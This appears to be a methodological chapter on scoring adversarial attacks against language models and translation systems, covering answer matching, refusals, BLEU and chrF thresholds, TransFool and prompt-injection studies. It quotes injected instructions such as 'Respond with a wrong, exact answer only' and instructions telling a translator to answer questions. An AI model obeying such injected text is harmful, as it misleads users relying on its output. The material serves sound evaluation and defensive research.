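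An output can also name both labels. Many instructions quote the permitted answers, so if a model merely repeats its instruction, a containment check marks it correct on every sample. Reasoning can also put the correct label in an output whose final answer is wrong. One question used by Vaugrante and colleagues offers five choices (Alabama, an orchestra, Tennessee, a violin case and Alaska) and asks for the state that comes first alphabetically. With a phrase about expertise added to the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that out of "Alabama, Tennessee, Alaska", Alaska came first, and gave Alaska as its final answer after the hash signs. A search of the whole output finds "Alabama" and marks the answer correct, while a search of only the text after the hash signs correctly marks it wrong.

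A program can catch simple negation, such as "not positive", by looking for "not" just before a label. It would need many more rules to handle "far from positive", or "Some readers would call this positive, but the tone is bitter". Other outputs give the right label without printing it, such as "The reviewer loved it" for a positive review. A person would accept this answer, but a program that looks for the word "positive" would wrongly record a successful attack.

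Checking whether the answer appears in the output is least reliable when the answer is a single letter. On a multiple-choice test with options A to D, almost every English sentence contains the letter "a", and many contain it as a word, so a match doesn't show that the model chose A. The scorer has to extract the chosen letter, or the model has to print only that letter.

### Wrong answers, unusable answers and refusals

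After an edit to the prompt, a model may give no recognisable label. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how the output will be used. A program that sorts reviews into two folders cannot use "The reviewer loved it", but a person reading it can still tell that the review is positive. If the output is an unfinished sentence or a repetition of the prompt, neither the program nor the person gets an answer, so the edit has made the model do its task worse.

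Some edits damage the formatting instruction itself. Human reviewers in PromptRobust rejected an edit to a multiple-choice prompt that asked for one of four letters. It changed "provide your response to the multiple-choice question by choosing" to "prescribes your rebuttal to the multiple-choice item by chooses". A model that responds by arguing with the question has arguably done as it was told. Such an edit should be excluded because it changed the task, but format failures should still count when the instruction is clear.

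Published averages suggest that format failures can account for much of an attack's apparent effect. Zhu and colleagues report that the chat model Vicuna lost an average of 87% of its accuracy on a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Even if Vicuna had scored 100% with the clean prompts, it would have averaged only 13% with the edited ones. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so Vicuna probably failed to print a recognisable label on most samples. Dolly seems to have done the same even with clean prompts.

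Differences between models may also partly reflect the format of their answers. Vicuna lost 69% of its score on average across the tasks it was tested on and Llama 2 lost 51%, while UL2, which had extensive supervised training on such tasks, lost 8%. The team left Vicuna and Llama 2 out of the attacks on reading comprehension, translation and mathematics because their outputs were "meaningless". On the classification tasks, some of UL2's advantage may come from its tendency to print only the label, which would be useful but is different from understanding an edited instruction. Prompts with three worked examples were also more robust, with an average loss of 21% against 33% or 34% for prompts without examples. Examples show the model what an answer should look like, so they may prevent format failures more than misjudgements.

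The explanation for a failure also depends on whether the model gave a wrong label or no label. Zhu and colleagues examined inputs that a model classified correctly with the clean prompt and incorrectly with the edited one. They estimated how strongly each word influenced the result, either from the gradient of the loss or from the change in the loss when they deleted the word. In one case the influence moved from "awful" in the review to "Qetermine", a misspelt word in the instruction. This shift could explain why a model prints "positive" for a bad review. But their display of these errors also has a code for a response that was "not available", and the weaker influence of "awful" would not explain why a model gave no label.

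A score of exactly zero may mean that the scorer does not suit the format of the outputs. Tran (2026) dropped one set of questions from *Not One Belief*, a study of how models change their answers during a conversation, because several models scored zero on it. Tran attributed the zeros to the answer matching and the output format. In an attack study, a score that fell to zero for this reason after an edit would look like a completely successful attack.

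Refusals can change a result just as much. El Hamdani and colleagues asked eight models 8,920 questions about cases and legislation, with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. When the prompt had no worked examples, this instruction raised the share of questions that the legal model SaulLM declined to answer from 0.1% to 85.6%. By the containment check, 68.3% of its remaining answers were right, which was only 9.9% of all the questions. Without the instruction, it answered nearly everything and got 60.9% right. An edit that made a model fail to follow such an instruction, or decline too often because of it, could therefore change the score greatly with little change in the model's ability to answer the questions.

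For these reasons an evaluator should count wrong answers, unusable answers and refusals separately. Suppose that 80 eligible inputs give these results after an edit:

| Perturbed output | Number |
|---|---|
| Right label, in the requested form | 38 |
| Right answer, in another form | 6 |
| Wrong answer | 20 |
| Unusable (no answer a reader could identify) | 12 |
| Refusal | 4 |

If the scorer accepts only the requested form, the ASR is 42/80, or 52.5%. Counting only wrong answers, unusable outputs and refusals gives 36/80, or 45%, which is the best single figure for a person who wanted an answer. Wrong answers alone give 25%, which is worth reporting separately because a user is likely to notice a refusal or a garbled output but may believe a wrong answer. If software will read the outputs, the 52.5% is also relevant, provided the evaluator calls it a failure rate for the required format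 and not a rate of wrong answers.

### Right answers in other words, wrong answers that mention the reference

In question answering, a correct answer may also fail to match the reference because people, places and works can have several names. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers exact matching misses. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and used a fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, to grade each answer against the reference. To test the grader, they labelled 1,080 answers by hand. The grader had accepted half of these despite the lack of an exact match, and had rejected the other half. They then weighted the results to reflect how often each kind occurred in the full data.

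| Question asks for | Right answers found by exact matching | Right answers found by the grader | Share of the grader's accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's spouse | 19.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
| The author of a work | 35.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| The manufacturer of a product | 18.6% | 100% | 90.8% |
| A musician's record label | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |

For the questions about spouses, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, and the grader accepted another 2,887. In a hand-checked sample of 135 of these additional answers, 129 were correct, which implies that exact matching had missed about 2,757 correct answers. The grader's 100% is an estimate from samples, and Gekhman and colleagues note that the true figure is probably slightly lower.

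Exact matching would probably find a larger share of the answers users actually see than these figures suggest. The figures for spouses cover about 315,000 answers, but three models each answering more than 400 questions 1,000 times would have produced more than a million. The totals therefore seem to include each distinct answer only once, so a rare phrasing counts as much as the usual one. Still, the table shows that exact matching can miss a large majority of the acceptable phrasings, even for questions the researchers chose because each had a single clear answer.

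The usual accuracy figure does not show this. Exact matching judged more than 98% of answers correctly for every kind of question, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 and almost any scorer can reject wrong answers. An attack study starts from right answers, so the share of right answers that the scorer accepts matters most.

Exact matching can produce a high attack success rate (ASR) for an edit that causes no wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly both before and after an edit, but each answer has only a 60% chance of matching the reference's wording, and whether it matches after the edit is independent of whether it matched before. About 60 answers match before the edit, so exact matching treats only those questions as eligible. After the edit, about 24 of those 60 answers no longer match, and the evaluator reports an ASR of about 40% even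 though all 24 are still correct.

Accepting aliases solves part of the problem. In the legal study, when SaulLM was given five worked examples and allowed to abstain, 36% of the answers it gave were correct by exact matching, 73% with aliases and 81% by containment. Most of the answers that exact matching counted as errors were correct but used a different name. For Mistral, the general model on which SaulLM is based, the figures were 8%, 11% and 63%. Aliases hardly helped Mistral because it tended to put its answer in a sentence. It ranked last of the eight models by exact matching and third by containment.

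However, containment also accepts some wrong answers. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a question about the jurisdiction of *Rummel v. Estelle*, for which the reference is "United States". An answer that places the case in "the state of Louisiana, United States" is wrong but contains the reference. If a model gave the right answer to the clean prompt and this one after an edit, a containment check would count the attack as a failure. Such errors arise easily with places, because people often name a town or state together with the country. The researchers looked for these cases by hand and wrote extra rules to correct the scoring.

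Reading comprehension often uses a score that gives partial credit. The F1 score compares the words of the output with the words of the reference. If the output has $a$ words, the reference has $b$ words and they share $m$ words, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}.$$

If the reference answer is two words long and the output matches it exactly, $F_1 = 4/4 = 1$. If the model puts the same two words into a correct 40-word answer, the score falls to $4/42$, or about 0.1. An edit that makes the model's answers longer can therefore appear to cause a large drop in performance. Vaugrante and colleagues rejected F1 because it marked correct outputs as wrong when their length differed too much from the reference. PromptRobust uses F1 for its reading-comprehension task, so longer answers could account for part of any drop in those scores.

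### Why containment works for short answers

A containment check worked very well in *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025). An output was correct if it contained the reference answer, so "Beijing, China" matched "Beijing". The study attacked seven models by adding text to factual questions, 1,000 from each of three datasets, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the attack. One attack put a false statement before the question, such as "Marie Curie was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physiology" before a question whose answer is Barbara McClintock. Another put an unrelated statement there. The average success rates were about 43% for the false statements and 26% for the unrelated ones.

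A third attack added "Respond with a wrong, exact answer only" to the prompt and succeeded about 55% of the time. A model that complies is following its instructions. Because the edit changed the task, the 55% success rate is weak evidence of fragility, and changing the scorer would not fix this.

Fastowski and colleagues then checked 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and found no scoring errors. This is good evidence that scoring errors are rare, but if the true error rate were 1.5%, a sample of this size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The sample is also small for each combination of model and attack, with only about ten answers per combination if it was spread evenly.

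The method worked well because the models were told to answer in one to three words. For a question about where in England Judi Dench was born, the reference was "York" and the wrong answer in the paper's example was "Birmingham". An answer this short has room for only one name, so a wrong answer rarely includes the right one as well. The researchers saw no negated answers or unlisted aliases in their sample. Even so, the method depends on the question. If the Dench question had not specified England, a model might have answered "New York", which contains "York" as a whole word.

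They say they added the word limit for the attack runs. If the clean answers used to determine eligibility were longer, they may have passed the containment check more easily than the perturbed answers did.

Tran's study shows how this check can fail on longer answers. It compared a model's answers before and after a simulated user sent a follow-up message, which raises the same scoring problem as a small edit to a prompt. The main scorer lowercased the text, removed articles and accepted an answer if it matched any listed name for the reference or if either text contained the other as whole words. It therefore marked "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct when the right answer was Edward Hopper.

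Mistral-7B often wrote longer answers that mentioned a suggested answer only to reject it. Tran took 139 questions that the model had got wrong twice and told it the right answer. The containment check marked 72% of its new answers correct, but another model that read the answers in full marked only 55% correct. When the message presented the right answer as a note that the system had retrieved, the figures were 71% by containment and 25% on a full reading, so nearly two-thirds of the answers that the containment check accepted were wrong.

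Checking whether the reference answer appears in the output is especially risky when the edit adds that answer to the prompt. The model can repeat it without giving it as its own answer, so a wrong response is marked correct. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking for a short answer after a marker, as Vaugrante and colleagues did, and searching only the text after the marker. A rule that rejects negated matches such as "not Edward Hopper", which Tran recommends, would also help, but it would not catch "Edward Hopper is a common guess, but the painter was Norman Rockwell".

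A model grader could replace the string match, but graders need testing too. Tran set a standard in advance that a grader had to meet, and the grader missed it, so containment remained the main scorer. Two people also labelled 300 answers without seeing the scorers' results. They agreed on 253 of the 272 answers that both found clear, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. They disagreed on the other 7%, which suggests that no scorer will match every reader.

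The grader in *Inside-Out* performed much better, but only after Gekhman and colleagues replaced simple grading instructions, which they found inadequate, with a step-by-step decision procedure adapted to each kind of question. The grader still sometimes reached the right conclusion and then printed the wrong letter, but simple rules could correct this. Vaugrante and colleagues similarly found that the task could influence the grader's verdict, and that the grading prompt had to be precise and specific to the task. They told GPT-4o to accept a response if the correct answer was "in essence occurring somewhere" in it, which is a containment check in ordinary language. This check did less harm than it might have because the grader normally saw only the text after the hash signs.

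### When the edit changes the form of the answer

A scorer that makes the same mistakes before and after an edit still distorts the ASR, but the distortion comes from only one source. An edit that changes how often the scorer is wrong is a bigger problem. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an edit, but the edit makes its answers wordier. If exact matching recognises 90% of the right answers when they are short and 40% when they are wordy, measured accuracy falls from 72% to 32%, even though true accuracy is still 80%.

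The legal study contains a real case of this size. Without worked examples or an instruction about abstaining, Phi-3 gave almost no answers that matched the reference exactly. Adding five examples to the prompt raised its exact-match score to 27% but lowered its containment score from 62.3% to 57.2%. This is a much bigger change than a typo, but it shows that the choice of scorer can reverse a conclusion. If an evaluator treated removing the examples as the attack, exact matching would give an ASR of nearly 100%, while containment would show a slight improvement in accuracy.

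The containment scores may be misleading here too. El Hamdani and colleagues noticed that models given no examples often named a state when the right jurisdiction was the whole country, and that examples corrected this. Answers like the one about Louisiana were therefore probably more common without examples, and containment would accept those that also mentioned the United States. So it is hard to tell from these scores whether the examples made Phi-3 less accurate.

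Small additions to a prompt can change the length of an answer. When Vaugrante and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", GPT-4o's outputs grew from 531 to 931 characters on average, while its accuracy hardly changed. Longer outputs have more room to mention options the model does not choose, so a containment check on the whole output would miss more wrong answers after the edit than before it, and the ASR would be too low. Exact matching on the whole output would instead count more correct answers as wrong, and the ASR would be too high.

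Extraction does not completely remove the difficulty. In Vaugrante and colleagues' procedure, the program scores the whole output if the model omits the hash signs. An edit that garbles the formatting instruction therefore causes the program to search a whole page instead of a few words for some outputs, which in effect changes the scorer halfway through the experiment. An evaluator can detect this by reporting how many clean and perturbed outputs contained the hash signs.

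Technical faults can have the same effect. In Tran's experiments, one model, Llama-3-8B, did not stop after its answer and went straight on to write a label for the next speaker. The whole-word search missed some correct answers because they were joined to that label. Cutting the text before the label changed the verdict on 9% to 19% of the answers to follow-up messages. A prompt edit that affects where a model stops could easily produce a change of that size without making any answer worse.

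Some of Tran's results closely resemble false successes in an attack study. In one condition, the user told the model it was wrong and then supplied the right answer, after which some previously correct answers were scored as incorrect. Judging by a looser check for aliases, at least 80% of these changes in each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset were matching errors rather than real losses.

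The evaluator must also use the same scorer to choose the eligible inputs and to count successes. Tran had decided in advance that a hypothesis would fail for a model if a message that supplied no answer corrected at least 15% of the model's persistent errors. For Llama-3-8B, containment gave 15 corrections out of 160, or 9.4%. Labels from the grader, with another model reading the cases where grader and containment disagreed, gave 24 out of 160, or exactly 15%, enough to reverse the conclusion. But under the new labels, nine of those 24 answers had already been right before the message, and containment had wrongly counted them as persistent errors. When Tran also used the new labels to select the errors, the figure was 15 out of 149, or 10.1%. An attack study that selects eligible inputs with one scorer and judges the perturbed outputs with another would make the same mistake in reverse,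 counting some answers as broken that were never right.

An evaluator can check the scorer by reading random samples of clean and perturbed outputs and working out its error rate on each. It helps if the perturbed sample includes both outputs the scorer accepted and outputs it rejected, since false successes are among the rejected ones and missed successes among the accepted ones. If the two error rates are similar and low, as they probably were for the one-to-three-word answers in *Injecting Falsehoods*, a containment check is good enough. If they differ, the evaluator can shorten the answers, improve the matching or correct the ASR for the measured errors.

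## Translation: BLEU thresholds and what they measure

Most sentences have many good translations, and the reference is only one of them, so evaluators rarely have a single short answer to search for. Instead, they score how closely an output resembles the reference and count the attack as successful if the score falls far enough. Most use BLEU, a measure of shared wording that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. Over a whole test set, BLEU tracks quality well enough to compare translation systems roughly. But calculating an attack success rate requires judging each output separately, and BLEU makes many mistakes on individual sentences.

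### How BLEU is calculated

BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output and finds the share that also occurs in the reference. If $p_n$ is that share for runs of $n$ words, $c$ is the number of words in the output and $r$ is the number in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

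The factor in front of the shares penalizes short outputs. Without it, a model could score 100 by printing only four consecutive words from the reference. BLEU also counts a run at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" more often than that doesn't raise the score.

Suppose the reference and the clean output are both "The committee approved the new budget on Monday", so the clean output has a BLEU score of 100. After an edit to the prompt, the model might write "The committee rejected the new budget on Monday", which reverses the meaning, or "The panel passed the new budget Monday", which keeps it.

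| | "The committee rejected…" | "The panel passed…" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Runs of three | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Penalty for length | 1 | 0.87 |
| BLEU | 59.5 | 0 |

The four shares for the reversed sentence multiply to 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.595. The paraphrase has no run of four words in common with the reference, so one of its shares is zero, which makes its whole score zero.

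Zeros like this are common in single sentences, and most software can smooth them. By default, sacreBLEU, a widely used program, replaces the first zero count with half a match and the next with a quarter of a match. The paraphrase then has half a match out of four, and its score rises from 0 to 24.1. A success rule based on sentence-level BLEU is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator reports the smoothing method along with the threshold.

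For a whole test set, the program adds up the matches and totals from all the sentences before it divides. If the two outputs above made up the test set, the shares would be 12/15, 7/13, 4/11 and 2/9, and the corpus BLEU would be 40.4. The average of the two unsmoothed sentence scores is 29.7. A corpus score can show that an edited instruction made translations worse overall, but not which sentences got worse.

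### Floors, ratios and falls to zero

Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the translation's BLEU score is below 20, regardless of how well the model did before the edit. A drop from 21 to 19 therefore counts as a success, while a drop from 90 to 25 does not. Some systems also start close to the threshold. The multilingual system mBART50 has a corpus BLEU of only 25.7 on a standard English–German test set with no attack, so many of its sentences would probably score below 20 before any edit. Such low scores may reflect the reference more than the quality of the translation.

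A relative rule compares the perturbed output's score with the clean output's. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) count an attack as successful if BLEU falls to less than half of its clean value. This adjusts for languages and sentences that are hard to translate, so it suits comparisons between systems better than a floor does. The evaluator still has to set a minimum quality for the clean translation, because a fall from 6 to 2 counts as a success even though the clean output may already have been useless.

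Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe their half rule as similar to one used by Ebrahimi and colleagues, but the two share little beyond dividing one BLEU score by another. Ebrahimi's rule for removing a single word counts an attack as successful if the ratio is at or above a threshold, which is the opposite direction from the half rule. In one of Ebrahimi's examples, with a ratio of 0.52, the attack removed a swear word but also made the sentence trail off into "so much of all that need to be".

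The same study gives a reason to be wary of untargeted BLEU scores in general. When an attack swapped two letters in every word of a German sentence, BLEU fell from about 32 to 4.9 with swaps chosen using the model's gradients and to 4.7 with random swaps. Both attacks would count as successful under almost any rule based on BLEU, so the success rule would not show whether using gradients made the attack any better.

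The strictest rule requires BLEU to fall to zero, as in some attacks on models that summarise code. Whether an output meets this rule can depend entirely on smoothing. If an edit removes the last four-word sequence that the output shares with the reference, the unsmoothed score drops to zero. With sacreBLEU's default smoothing, losing that sequence lowers the score by only 16%, and the score stays above zero as long as the output shares even one word with the reference.

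In the budget example, the half rule gets both outputs wrong. The reversed sentence keeps 59.5% of the clean score, so the attack counts as a failure (a missed success). The paraphrase scores 0 or 24.1, below 50 either way, so the attack counts as a success although the translation is acceptable (a false success). Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because the wrong translation has the higher score and any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the reversal.

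Real systems make errors like "rejected" for "approved". *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) reports that changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help about the heat made Google's system translate the temperature into German as 22°C, a comfortable 72°F. Counting the number, the unit and each punctuation mark as words, that output scores about 63 BLEU against a correct translation. In another case, changing "gray" to "grey" made Systran, a commercial system, translate the word as *froh*, "happy". These are among the most harmful errors a translation system can make, and a BLEU threshold is likely to miss them because the rest of the sentence is right.

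### TransFool and the search for a lower score

TransFool attacks dedicated translation systems, not chat models, and it edits the sentence to be translated instead of an instruction. The attacker can read the model's parameters. TransFool shifts the words' numerical representations in a direction that should make the correct translation less likely while keeping the sentence fluent and close to the original. It then replaces each representation with that of the nearest real word or word fragment, and repeats the process up to 500 times.

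Under the half rule, TransFool succeeded on between 57.5% and 73.8% of sentences, depending on the system and the languages. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also measured the damage with chrF, which compares short runs of characters instead of words. With $P$ the average share of the output's character runs that occur in the reference, and $R$ the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, the usual version is

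$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

for runs of one to six characters, which gives more weight to $R$. On the English–French version of Marian, one of the systems attacked, BLEU fell by 57% but chrF by only 23%. Across all the language pairs in the main experiment, the falls were 53% to 74% in BLEU and 22% to 31% in chrF.

Part of the gap comes from how the two metrics count matches. One changed word can break up to four of the four-word sequences that BLEU counts, so BLEU drops steeply, while most of the character sequences that chrF counts survive. "Less than half the clean score" is therefore a much harder test in chrF than in BLEU, and an evaluator can't use the same threshold for both. The gap alone doesn't show that chrF is the more accurate metric.

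With chrF, the half rule makes the same two errors on the budget example, because the reversed sentence scores 77.5 and the paraphrase 46.2.

A more serious problem is that TransFool's search stops when BLEU reaches 0.4 of the clean score. The program tries successive edits, checks the translation's BLEU about 27 times per sentence on average, and keeps the first edit that passes. The attack then counts as a success if BLEU is below 0.5 of the clean score. This search finds edits that damage the translation, but it also finds edits that only move it away from the reference's wording, and both count as successes. The kNN attack, which replaces words with near neighbours and chooses them by the model's loss instead of BLEU, had a success rate of 36.5% on Marian English–French, against TransFool's 69.4%. Some of that difference may be due to the different search criteria.

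A comparison with another attack, WSLS, points the same way. Both attacked mBART50 from English to Chinese without access to its parameters:

| Attack | Success rate | Fall in BLEU | Fall in chrF | Share of source tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 63.3% | 71% | 27% | 14.8% |
| WSLS | 40.0% | 72% | 52% | 32.4% |

WSLS lowered BLEU by as much as TransFool did and chrF by nearly twice as much, yet its success rate was 23 points lower. TransFool may still be the better attack, because WSLS changed far more of each sentence, but the success rate alone is a misleading measure of the damage. It also matters whether BLEU is calculated per sentence or over the whole corpus. If 40% of sentences lost more than half their BLEU and the rest lost half or less, the average loss per sentence could not exceed 70%. The reported 72% is therefore presumably a fall in corpus BLEU, while the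 success rate is calculated from individual sentences.

Human ratings provide independent evidence that TransFool does some real harm. Sadrizadeh and colleagues asked people to rate French translations of the edited English sentences. For successful attacks, the raters preferred the reference written for the unedited sentence to the system's translation. The sample was small (90 sentences, two raters each), and the team dropped sentences on which the two raters differed by 30 points or more out of 100. Still, this is better support than another BLEU score would be, because the search could not optimise for the raters' opinions.

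### When the right translation changes too

An edit to the source sentence usually changes the correct translation as well. In one of TransFool's examples, the original begins "The most eager is Oregon", and the attack replaces "Oregon" with "Quebec". A perfect translation would now mention Quebec and lose points because the reference mentions Oregon. The system also left out the part about being the most eager, which is a real error, so the fall in BLEU reflects both the outdated reference and the system's mistake.

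In a short sentence, the harmless part can be enough on its own to meet the half rule. Suppose an edit to the source changes "approved" to "rejected" and "Monday" to "Friday", and the model translates both changes faithfully. The output scores 41.1 against the old reference, so a correct translation counts as a successful attack.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a rule that allows for this by comparing the damage to the translation with the damage to the source. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $x'$ the edited version, $y$ the reference, $f$ the translation system and $s$ a similarity score from 0 to 1. The relative damage to the translation is

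$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y, f(x)) - s(y, f(x'))}{s(y, f(x))}\right)$$

and the success score is

$$S = s(x, x') + d$$

An attack succeeds if $S > 1$, or equivalently if $d > 1 - s(x, x')$, so the translation must lose more than the source did. If the source in the example above had the same word order as the English, its BLEU similarity to the original after the edit would be about 0.41. The translation loses 0.59, so the sum is 1 and the attack correctly counts as a failure.

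The paper works through two cases in which an attack introduced typos into a French sentence, using chrF for both similarities:

| | Sentence about lawsuits | Sentence about 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited source | "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès" | "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" |
| Reference | "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits" | "This is from July, 1969" |
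| Clean output | "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" | "This was in July 1969" |
| Perturbed output | "de plus" | "This is. in 1969" |
| Source similarity | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Damage to the translation | 0.84 | 0 |
| Success score | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The verdict on the lawsuits sentence seems right, although the clean output was already so poor that a strict evaluator might not consider the input eligible. The verdict on the other sentence is hard to defend, because the perturbed output has lost "July", half of the information in the sentence, yet scores no damage. This is because the typos also happened to change "This was" to "This is", which the reference contains. The two typos cut the source similarity to 0.54 because the sentence is only four words long, though any French reader would still understand it. The formula is sensible, but it depends on the similarity score.

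To find the best score for the purpose, Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning and well formed). The pairs included 900 French sentences with their edited versions, and 1,200 English references with a system's translations, of which 900 were translations of edited sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The correlations with the automatic scores were:

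| Score | French source sentences | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

METEOR is a word-based score that also recognises synonyms and different forms of the same word. It needs language-specific resources, which are richest for English, and chrF's lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. chrF's lead over BLEU is clear in both languages. Even so, chrF's correlation of 0.497 with people's ratings means that it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings, and BLEU's 0.357 means that it accounts for about an eighth. These figures justify preferring chrF for averages, but give little support for using either score to decide whether one particular translation is wrong.

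The rule changed which attacks looked effective. With up to three words changed per sentence, unrestricted substitutions usually damaged the translations most, lowering chrF by about 25%. But they changed the source so much that their average success score was mostly just below 1. Only swapping letters inside words consistently averaged above 1. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that this result may be partly due to chrF, which scores a word with two swapped letters as largely intact and a synonym as a different string. When measured with METEOR, near-synonyms preserved the source better than letter swaps in Czech and German, but not in French.

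The rule becomes very lenient when the edit is tiny. If a typo leaves the source at a similarity of 0.9, a fall of just over 10% in the translation's score is enough for success. For the budget sentence, with chrF as the score, the reversal would get $0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125$ and count as a success, which the half rule missed. But the paraphrase would get $0.9 + 0.538 = 1.438$ and wrongly count as an even clearer success. The rule corrects for edits that change the right translation, but it doesn't stop the metric from giving a correct paraphrase a low score.

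Translating the output back into the original language removes the need for the old reference. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) describes an earlier criterion that compares each source sentence with its own round-trip translation and measures how much less similar the pair is for the edited sentence than for the original. A faithful translation of "Quebec" is therefore not penalized. However, the error may lie in the system that translates back, so the paper adds a second round trip to make sure that the system under attack is at fault. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran a single round trip on TransFool's edits and found an average similarity of 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for edited ones. That drop is much smaller than the 57% fall in BLEU, though the two were measured with different metrics.

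If the attack changes only the instruction, the old reference remains valid and the success rule needs no source term.

### Outputs that do the wrong task

A chat model can fail at translation in ways that a dedicated system rarely does. It can answer a question instead of translating it, reply in the wrong language, or add comments to a good translation, and BLEU is a poor measure of all three failures.

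Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*, put a sentence before each question telling the model to answer it instead of translating it. One reference translation was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" They report a BLEU score of 23 for a good translation that differed only in using "films" instead of "movies" and "offensiveness" instead of "being offensive". An output that answered the question, "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive", scored 39.

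The answer repeats a long stretch of the question, as answers often do. The size of the gap in BLEU scores seems to depend on the settings. With punctuation marks counted as separate words, the translation as printed scores about 44 and the answer about 45. If a model switched from the translation to the answer, its BLEU score would not fall, so the attack would count as a failure under the half rule and as zero damage under Michel's.

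Every source sentence in their data was a question, so Sun and Miceli-Barone counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. This check is crude and works only for questions, but it is useful and its failures are easy to spot. When Llama 2 was asked to translate out of English without a worked example, most of its outputs ended in a question mark, but its BLEU score stayed below 10 because it was copying the English question. In another case the outputs were blank. They correctly failed the check, but not because the model had answered the questions.

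In a follow-up covering the systems entered in a 2024 translation competition, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, added several more checks. They compared each output with the reference translation and with a set of possible answers, to see which it resembled more. They ran a program that identifies languages, and they asked GPT-4o-mini whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The averages over types of system were:

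| Check | No attack | Instruction to answer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Output ends in a question mark | 94% | 81% |
| Closer to the translation than to the answers, by BLEU | 66% | 54% |
| Closer to the translation than to the answers, by chrF++ | 89% | 77% |
| Output in the right language | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini: a translation | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini: an answer | 6% | 27% |

chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts words and pairs of words. With no attack, a third of the outputs did not score higher on BLEU against the reference translation than against the reference answers, although GPT-4o-mini labelled only 6% as answers. One likely reason is that there were many reference answers but only one reference translation. Without smoothing, ties at zero would also count against the translation. The BLEU comparison is nearly useless for detecting wrong-task outputs, and the chrF++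 version is tolerable.

Combining the checks made successful attacks harder to detect. Miceli-Barone and Sun averaged all the measures that indicate a successful attack into one score. This score was 0.27 with no attack and 0.29 with the instruction to answer, while the share of outputs that GPT-4o-mini judged to be answers rose from 6% to 27%. The average barely changed because the weak checks diluted the strong one. An evaluator would do better to give each output one label (translation, answer, wrong language or other) and count the labels separately, as in classification.

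Those attacks tell the model to do something else, and ordinary typos can have a milder form of the same effect. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors only to the instruction, leaving the source sentence and the names of the languages intact. One of their edited prompts begins "Tranzlate dhiss from". They tested six language models with four instructions from a translation competition, on 500 sentences in each of three language pairs. Spelling errors lowered the scores more than clumsy phrasing did, and the choice of instruction affected them more than most realistic errors did.

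They then read a sample of the translations, including the ones with the lowest scores. For most models, the translation changed little as the errors increased. The scores fell mainly because the models added text around it, such as "here is your translation", the name of the language, a copy of the source sentence or an explanation of the wording. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because it added less text, so a lower score was more likely to mean a worse translation. Some models produced valid translations even from instructions too garbled for a person to read, presumably because the language names and the source sentence made the task clear.

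Extra text can easily push an accurate translation below a BLEU threshold. If a model puts "Sure! Here is the translation you asked for:" before a word-for-word copy of the budget reference, BLEU falls from 100 to 38.9, and the half rule counts the attack as a success. chrF works better in this case, giving a score of 83.5, because it gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the output. As with badly formatted labels, the extra text matters mainly if software will use the output as it stands. An evaluator can separate format from translation quality by removing the extra text from both clean and perturbed outputs before scoring, and reporting how often it appeared.

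### Learned metrics and model graders

Some translation metrics are neural networks trained to predict the scores that people give to translations. COMET uses the source, the output and the reference, while BLEURT uses only the output and the reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the 2025 version of Google's MetricX, which is broadly similar. Training on human ratings allows these metrics to give credit for "panel" in place of "committee", which BLEU can't do. This should reduce the number of paraphrases wrongly counted as successful attacks.

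Sadrizadeh and colleagues repeated their attack on Marian English–French with BLEURT in place of BLEU. The success rate was 72.6%, close to the 69.4% they got with BLEU, and the average BLEURT score fell from 0.73 to 0.32. They conclude that other metrics can give similar results. But they used BLEURT both to guide the search and to judge success, so the similar rates show only that the attack can lower whichever score it targets. A stronger test would be to run the search with BLEU, score the same outputs with BLEURT, and count how many attacks still succeeded.

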